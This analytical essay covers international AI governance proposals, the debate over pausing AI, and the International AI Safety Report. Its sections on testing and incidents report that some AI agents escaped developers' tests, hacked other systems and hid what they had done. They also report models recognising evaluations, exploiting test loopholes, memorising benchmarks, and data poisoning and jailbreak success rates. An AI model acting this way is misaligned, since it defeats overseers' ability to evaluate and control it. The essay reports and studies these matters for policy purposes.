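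The argument from arbitrage is weaker. A developer that wants to sell in Europe cannot escape the AI Act by moving its offices. But it could keep its riskiest tests outside Europe and argue that the Act doesn't cover them. Some lawyers already argue that a research exemption excludes such testing. If they are right, the gap is in the Act itself, and a common international duty to report would help only if it covered unreleased models.

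Interoperable reporting matters most when one incident affects several countries, because investigators would struggle to combine reports that define incidents or measure severity differently. The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* partly addresses this with 29 criteria that countries can adapt to their own laws. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being* (2026) goes further, proposing an international scale of AI risks like the one for nuclear events. It also proposes joint investigations and common procedures for collecting evidence, modeled on the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime. These may be more useful than another reporting form when an AI agent has hacked a company in another country.

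The framework rightly implies that governments should share reports of such incidents, but it is less helpful on the details that would decide whether a reporting scheme worked. A full report might reveal a security hole before anyone has fixed it, and companies may tell a regulator less if they expect the regulator to pass everything to foreign governments. The Commission's response also shows how much one large market can do without a treaty, at least after harm has occurred.

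### Whether rivals will agree

The four factors show why states would gain from cooperation, but not that they will cooperate. The areas with the most to gain may be the hardest to negotiate. For example, two rivals could both benefit from sharing evaluations of dangerous models, but refuse because the results would reveal what each side can do. A negotiating agenda therefore requires ranking areas by what governments might accept, as well as by how much they would benefit.

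There are some grounds for hope. The United States and China, along with 26 other countries and the EU, signed the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, which acknowledged that advanced AI carries serious risks. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. But neither the declaration nor the nuclear statement provides for inspections. Clare has long recommended unofficial meetings between rivals, and ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) credits such meetings with consensus statements that informed later official talks.

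Most other agreements are similarly weak. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes that many initiatives rely on voluntary commitments or broad principles. At the Seoul summit in 2024, countries agreed to launch a network of national AI safety institutes and to work on common thresholds for severe risks. Both plans fit the paper's conclusions about evaluations and risk management. The OECD's framework, which ITU dates to early 2025, fits its conclusion about incident monitoring. In each case, governments have begun with shared methods and left enforcement to individual countries.

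The main exception is the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, the first binding international treaty on AI. The Council began the process in spring 2022 and the negotiations took roughly two years, according to GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026). States outside Europe can join, but each country can decide how to apply the convention to private companies, which develop most of the advanced models.

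Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, drew on the history of other international regimes and found that a central organisation could be more efficient and have more political power. But it could also be slow and brittle, and strict rules make it harder to persuade states to join. Capture is another danger. *Position* warns that technical standards can entrench large companies and shut out small firms and firms from poorer countries, which have less money to spend on compliance.

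This objection doesn't necessarily undermine Dennis and colleagues' framework, because an area can need cooperation without needing a central body. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) predicts that AI governance will remain a network of governments, companies and standards bodies, as in finance and food safety, because nobody has the capacity or authority to run it all. A network is easier to start than a central body and harder for one interest to capture, but it is also easier to ignore, which is a serious weakness if the aim is to stop one state from building something that endangers the rest.

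### A treaty for the most dangerous AI

Earlier in 2024, Clare and Duncan Cass-Beggs led the writing of a CIGI discussion paper that proposes a much stronger system. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) calls for a treaty with three aims: sharing the benefits of AI, reducing its global risks and making legitimate decisions about its future.

In a framework convention, states first agree on goals, principles and procedures. They then negotiate separate protocols with specific commitments, so a dispute about one subject doesn't have to delay the others. The UN climate convention works this way. Cass-Beggs and colleagues want an early protocol on catastrophic harm from deliberate misuse or a loss of human control. They argue that such harm could be enormous and might be possible within a few years, and that all states share an interest in avoiding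 it. The protocol would sort AI systems into four tiers.

| Risk to global public safety | What the protocol would allow |
|---|---|
| Negligible | Development without common international restrictions |
| Manageable | Development under licence, with national licensing to global standards |
| Tolerable | Development and use only in a joint international laboratory |
| Unacceptable | No development anywhere until better safety measures exist |

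A council of states would set the thresholds, and a scientific commission would assess how risky each type of system is. An agency would write standards and check compliance, and an adjudicator would settle disputes. The joint laboratory would have the only computers authorised to train systems above the limit for licensed development. The authors suggest that politicians look to other industries when deciding how much risk to accept. Nuclear regulators, for instance, typically require the chance of severe core damage to be below one in 10,000 a year.

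That comparison also shows how hard the scheme would be to run. Engineers can estimate a reactor's failure rate from its parts, but the paper acknowledges that methods for assessing AI risk are at an early stage. When scientists disagree, it recommends taking a range of reasonable estimates and giving the most weight to the more cautious ones. Estimates can differ as widely as Clare's and Grilo's did for war, so much would depend on who decides which ones are reasonable.

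The joint laboratory is meant to remove the pressure on racing companies or countries to cut corners. It would also put the most powerful AI in the world under one institution. Cass-Beggs and colleagues list the concentration of power as a possible subject for another protocol, but a state asked to close its own projects would surely want that question settled before it agreed.

This proposal is also in tension with the framework that Clare co-authored a few months later. Several of the protocol's possible obligations are in areas where the framework finds a strong case for international agreement, including rules for compute providers, risk management and the accreditation of safety evaluators. But in the scenario where AI advances quickly and nobody knows how to control it, states would also have to keep computing power away from anyone outside the system, which amounts to international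 control of chip distribution. The framework rates the case for that as lower or mixed. The two can be reconciled if chip controls become worthwhile only when the danger is extreme, or if the main suppliers can enforce them alone. Otherwise the treaty depends on one of the areas where the case for agreement is weakest.

Cass-Beggs and colleagues admit that their plan would need arguably unprecedented cooperation, and that geopolitical tension makes AI development more secretive and harder to control. They would begin with a core group of countries and extend the protocol to all countries later. Villalobos and Maas (2024), in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, also favour a framework convention, but would attach specific obligations to issues where states' views already converge, which seems easier to achieve. Cass-Beggs and colleagues instead start with the issue they consider most urgent, and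 hope that fear of a shared disaster will bring states together.

Proposals for a broad instrument with separate parts have continued. NYU CIC's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) recommends that the UN's new forum produce a roadmap with annexes for governments to negotiate, rather than another declaration of principles.

### The argument over a pause

The fourth tier of the CIGI plan would stop the most dangerous projects until somebody can make them safe. Clare (2023), in *Pausing AI might be good policy, but it's bad politics*, had already argued that campaigners should ask for something like this instead of a general pause. The post opens with the example of people who oppose new housing near their homes. They rarely say they are against housing. Instead, they ask for homes that are affordable, suit the existing residents and leave room for wildlife. These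 conditions are hard to argue with, and enough of them can stop construction as effectively as a ban.

Clare thought supporters of an AI pause could learn from this and demand that a company building an unusually large model with surprising capabilities prove it safe before release. He also thought this demand was closer to what people worried about AI ideally want, which is safe progress rather than an end to progress.

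One commenter on *Pausing AI might be good policy, but it's bad politics* replied that requiring proof of safety before release amounts to a pause if nobody knows how to prove a model safe. Clare could accept that, since the housing example works similarly. But AI companies would then have as much reason to fight the requirement as a pause, and the wording is unlikely to fool them. The same commenter worried that weaker rules would gain less time and persuade the public that the danger had passed. A condition on release also does nothing about accidents in testing, such as the agent incidents of 2026.

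Others doubted the comparison with housing, because construction companies are much less powerful than AI companies and countries don't race each other to build homes. One commenter pointed to climate protest, where Extinction Rebellion's demand for net-zero emissions in Britain by 2025 may have made a 2050 target look moderate. On this view, a movement for a pause helps the people who ask for less. Another argued that opponents of nuclear power and other technologies had succeeded by opposing them openly.

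Polling gave Clare some support. A commenter reported a survey in which 70% of the public wanted AI regulation modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration, with 21% against. A pause on AI research was less popular but still had majority support, with 51% in favour and 25% against. These figures don't measure how people would react once a campaign against either idea began.

The dispute has since moved from forums to Congress, where Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to halt data centre construction. Leicht then argued in *Press Play To Continue* that a pause is both bad policy and bad politics, which is further than Clare went. *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* answers that a pause is meant to gain time to improve the situation. How much time a national pause would gain depends on what other countries do. One of Clare's commenters had warned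 that strict regulation would move development to countries without it, and another replied that this was just as true of a pause.

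## The International AI Safety Report and Clare's part in it

Governments that can't agree on a treaty or a pause may still agree to study AI together. The International AI Safety Report grew out of the Bletchley summit of November 2023, where governments asked for a shared scientific account of what advanced AI can do and what risks it poses. Clare told The AI Policy Podcast that these governments had been hearing everything from hype to predictions of doom, with little agreement on the technical facts.

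The report covers general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can perform a wide range of tasks, such as writing, coding and making images. Each full edition reviews research on what these systems can do, what risks they pose and how to manage those risks. The report makes no policy recommendations.

### Who writes it

The British government commissioned the report, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, and the UK AI Security Institute houses its secretariat. Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the project and has final responsibility for the text. Two lead writers, three chapter leads and a larger writing group work under him. Specialists comment on early drafts. A combined draft then goes to companies, civil society groups, an Expert Advisory Panel and senior researchers whom Bengio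 has chosen as advisers.

Governments and international organisations nominate the panel's members. Australia's member was Liming Zhu, a research director at its national science agency, according to the Australian government's page on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Members give only technical feedback, and the panel does not endorse policies.

Britain's role has caused some confusion about whose report it is. In *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety*, Ali called what appears to be the first edition a "U.K. government report". Clare said on The AI Policy Podcast that the secretariat only helps to deliver the report, and that Bengio and the writers decide what goes into it. Stephen Casper, who led the section on technical safeguards, added that the writers did not have to accept comments from companies or governments. One prominent AI organisation disliked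 a paragraph but could not get it changed. This is decent evidence that the report is independent of industry. It is less independent of Bengio, who picks the senior advisers and makes the final decisions.

Others led the first edition, published in January 2025. Daniel Privitera and Sören Mindermann were interim leads for the second until Clare and Carina Prunkl, who specialises in the ethics of technology, took over. Clare and Prunkl are listed as lead writers on the title pages of the First Key Update (October 2025), the Second Key Update (November 2025) and the full report (3 February 2026). The title pages don't show who wrote which passage, and according to a disclaimer in the full report, the text doesn't necessarily represent any one writer's views. Clare's own opinions therefore have to come from other sources, mainly the podcast.

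The Key Updates are short reports published between full editions. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained the need for them in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. In January 2025, models that reason step by step were new and nobody was sure how much they would matter. By October, millions of people used them every day. The three writers argued that people get used to each advance so quickly that they lose track of how fast AI is improving.

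### What AI systems can do

The First Key Update attributed much of the recent progress to new ways of training and running models more than to larger models. Developers reward a model for reaching correct answers and let it work through intermediate steps before it replies. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) reported in *International AI Safety Report 2025* that AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, enough for a gold medal. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of over 2,500 questions written by experts, the best models scored about 26% in August 2025, up from under 5% for models released in early 2024.

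AI systems did much worse on realistic work. The best AI agents completed fewer than 40% of tasks in simulated customer service and 30% of 175 tasks in a simulated software firm. Studies of programmers using AI had mixed results. In large workplace experiments, developers with AI help completed 26% more tasks, but 16 experienced developers working on code they knew well took 19% longer with it.

In February 2026, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reported that AI agents succeeded about 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person half an hour. A year earlier, agents had reached that success rate only on tasks that take a person under ten minutes. The length of task they could complete with that success rate had doubled about every seven months for six years. At that pace, it would grow from half an hour to a full working day in four more doublings, or about 28 months. The report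 projected that if the trend continued, agents would complete tasks of several days by 2030.

That projection may be too slow. The First Key Update also reported that the length of task agents complete half the time had grown from 18 minutes to over two hours in a year, doubling about every four and a half months. At that rate, four doublings take 18 months. One fast year is weaker evidence than a six-year trend, and the two measures use different success rates, but a reader who saw only the seven-month figure could easily underestimate future progress.

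The February report also listed things that most experts agreed AI could not do, including solving maths and science problems that require novel insight. That last item became outdated in October 2026, when OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open problem about how hard it is to find approximate solutions. Scott Aaronson (October 2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, reported the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz's view that the proof uses a completely new construction.

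Another item on the list was independently carrying out projects that take several days. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner described moving about 535,000 lines of code from one programming language to another in 11 days, with one engineer supervising the AI model Claude. The work was not fully independent because of this supervision, but it went far beyond the half-hour tasks in the report.

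### Tests before release

Companies and governments rely on pre-release tests to find out whether a model is dangerous. The reports give two main reasons to trust such tests less than before. The first is that a model may have seen the questions during training. The First Key Update highlighted a rise in scores from about 40% to over 60% on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems. It also cited an analysis in which models reproduced up to 35% of the text of those problems word for word, against 18% for similar tasks, which suggests that the models had memorised some of the problems.

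In February 2026, OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value (Epoch AI, *SWE-bench Verified*, September 2026). Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests OpenAI checked rejected correct solutions. Clare and his colleagues had therefore spotted part of the weakness, but still put the score among their main findings.

The second reason is that models can often tell when they are being tested. In October 2025, Bengio and colleagues described only a small number of studies of this behaviour, mostly in laboratories. Four months later, they wrote that the behaviour had become more common and that models were also exploiting loopholes in tests. Dangerous capabilities could therefore go unnoticed until after release. The problem has since become much worse. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that,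 in one test, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

Clare told The AI Policy Podcast that one doesn't have to assume the model has a strategy to explain this behaviour. But researchers don't understand what causes it, so they can't be sure that a model will act in use as it did in the test. Casper pointed out that even a good test gives only a lower limit on how badly a model can behave, because testers may not find the worst behaviour. His example was a version of ChatGPT that OpenAI released before discovering how readily it agreed with users, including some who were thinking of suicide.

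### How well safeguards work

The *International AI Safety Report*'s Second Key Update (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers can combine imperfect safeguards so that one may catch what another misses, a strategy called defence-in-depth. Developers can remove dangerous material from the training data, teach the model to refuse harmful requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and watch for misuse after release.

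Attackers given ten attempts could still get past the safeguards of major models about half the time. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be only about 7%. A safeguard that stops 93% of individual attacks can therefore still be poor protection against a persistent attacker. Defence-in-depth, which layers several safeguards, is appealing because two filters that each miss one attack in ten could together miss only one in a hundred. But this holds only if the attacks that get past the first filter are no more likely than others to get past the second.

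Some attacks also take little effort. As few as 250 malicious documents in a model's training data can make the model misbehave when it receives a particular prompt. But Casper said on the podcast that experts at the UK AI Security Institute now needed 10 to 12 hours to break the safeguards they tested, up from only minutes.

Clare said he learned more from the work on risk management than from almost any other part of the 2026 report, and came away with "a lot of reasons to be optimistic" about technical safety. He thought steady progress had received less attention than dramatic failures. He was more worried about whether companies would use the safeguards they have. At least 12 companies had published frameworks for managing the risks of more capable models, more than twice as many as a year earlier. But the frameworks differ even in which risks they cover.

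These grounds for optimism apply mainly to models that a company keeps on its own computers. Anyone can download an open-weight model, switch off its external filters and retrain it to drop its refusals. Casper estimated that a search of Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, would find about 8,000 altered in this way. The Second Key Update put open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones, so a safeguard that works only on closed models may delay misuse by less than a year.

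### Acting on incomplete evidence

AI capabilities change quickly, but evidence about their effects takes time to collect. The report calls the resulting problem the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may adopt ineffective or harmful rules that are hard to remove. If it waits for conclusive evidence, AI may harm people in the meantime.

Biological weapons are the clearest case. In one study, language models were better at troubleshooting virology experiments than 94% of the experts tested. But many studies in this area had not been peer reviewed or independently replicated, and researchers disagreed about how much AI would help a realistic attacker. Anthropic could not determine whether its Claude Opus 4 model had crossed the threshold for stronger safeguards, so it applied them as a precaution. OpenAI made a similar choice with GPT-5. These were sensible decisions for companies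 that could later relax their own safeguards. A law is harder to reverse, and it also binds companies whose models pose no such danger.

Clare said on the podcast that Prunkl objects to the word "dilemma" because governments can also choose to produce better evidence. The report is an attempt to do that. Prunkl is right that there are more than two choices, but a government still has to decide what to do while the research is under way.

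The UN's scientific panel on AI described the same problem in July 2026, warning that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). Bengio co-chairs that panel too, so its warning is not really independent confirmation.

When the podcast's host asked what policymakers should do, Clare gave his own view. China Daily quoted him as saying that their priority should be to better understand the "potentially quite wild situation that we're in". He suggested that governments hire people who can deal with AI companies without being overwhelmed by technical detail, invest in tests that better predict how systems will behave in use, and consider requiring companies to share more information. He also wanted societies to prepare for failures, for example by protecting important computer systems against attack.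 Most of this would be useful whether AI advances quickly or slowly, so it is easier to defend before the evidence is complete.

### The missing American nominee

The 2026 report lists China but not the United States among the countries with a nominee on its advisory panel. The list begins with "including", so it could be incomplete, but it contains 29 countries, the same number given on Bengio's web page on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The Key Updates of late 2025 mentioned 30 countries, so the United States may have been the one that left.

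Bengio confirmed that the United States had declined to back the 2026 report, though he said it had commented on earlier drafts. The US Department of Commerce, which appeared in the 2025 edition, did not respond to a request for comment, so the reason remains unclear.

The American government may have disliked something in the text, or it may have been avoiding international commitments. It left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in the month before the report came out. Vice President JD Vance had told the 2025 AI summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety", as Axios (2025) reported. These events fit the second explanation better, but that is an inference.

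Lack of interest in testing AI is a less likely reason. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in mid-2026 the US government asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners so that its capabilities could be assessed. The government had earlier directed Anthropic to restrict two models because of their hacking abilities. It seems willing to examine dangerous capabilities when it sets the terms.

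The absence probably did little damage to the science. Many American researchers worked on the report, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed it. No Chinese AI company is listed as a reviewer, although the report discusses several Chinese models. The political damage is greater. Clare has long worried that tension between the United States and China makes cooperation harder, and shared evidence is most useful if both governments accept it.

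### Whether the format works

A report that has to satisfy nominees from 29 countries might understate the risks. The February report described loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it, and judged that current systems lacked the capabilities to cause this. Seven months later, after the agent incidents of 2026, Bengio said in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* that the agents had also tried to hide what they had done. He spoke of an "unprecedented threat", much stronger language than the report used.

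The February judgement may still be correct. An agent that breaks out of a test and hacks another system has done something dangerous, but people can still shut it down. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as of July 2026. METR's best guess, in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. The February report gave the same reason, which becomes weaker as models become more capable.

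The report tends to be cautious about its own claims. Casper said that he and Clare had searched it for words such as "uncertain", "unclear" and "debate" and found 283 of them in about 150 pages. Some readers might still suspect it of overstating the danger, because its chair, Bengio, has warned publicly about AI for years and its second edition concentrates on risks from the most advanced systems. The first edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, but Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope, partly to avoid repeating the UN panel's work. They wrote that including a risk does not mean it is likely or severe, though a reader who sees eight risks in a row could easily miss that. The senior advisers included Geoffrey Hinton, who shares many of Bengio's fears, and Arvind Narayanan, a well-known sceptic of such predictions.

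A text this uncertain can be acceptable to everyone and still leave a government unsure what to plan for. The report presents four OECD scenarios for 2030, ranging from a complete stall to AI that matches or surpasses people at cognitive work. It calls all four plausible and doesn't say which is most likely. Clare defended the scenarios as a way to make uncertainty concrete when it would be tempting to "throw up your hands". The report does give some probabilities elsewhere. In a pilot study, AI forecasting experts gave a 20% chance that AI progress in the next few years would speed up enough to fit six years' worth into two, while skilled general forecasters gave 8%. The scenarios would be more useful with probabilities like these attached. The stall scenario can now be dropped, because it required progress to stall after 2025.

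The more serious weakness is that the report dates quickly. The February report drew on evidence from before December 2025 and acknowledged that reviews like it are "static snapshots in a rapidly moving field". Clare sees an advantage in the slower pace. He called the report a "narrative checkpoint", a chance to step back from the daily news and work out which developments mattered. That is a good reason to keep a yearly edition, but a government making decisions about a new model needs something more recent. The Key Updates were meant to provide that, and the two in 2025 came out within about a month of each other. None seems to have followed the February report, even though in 2026 AI systems first proved famous conjectures and agents first escaped from their developers' tests.
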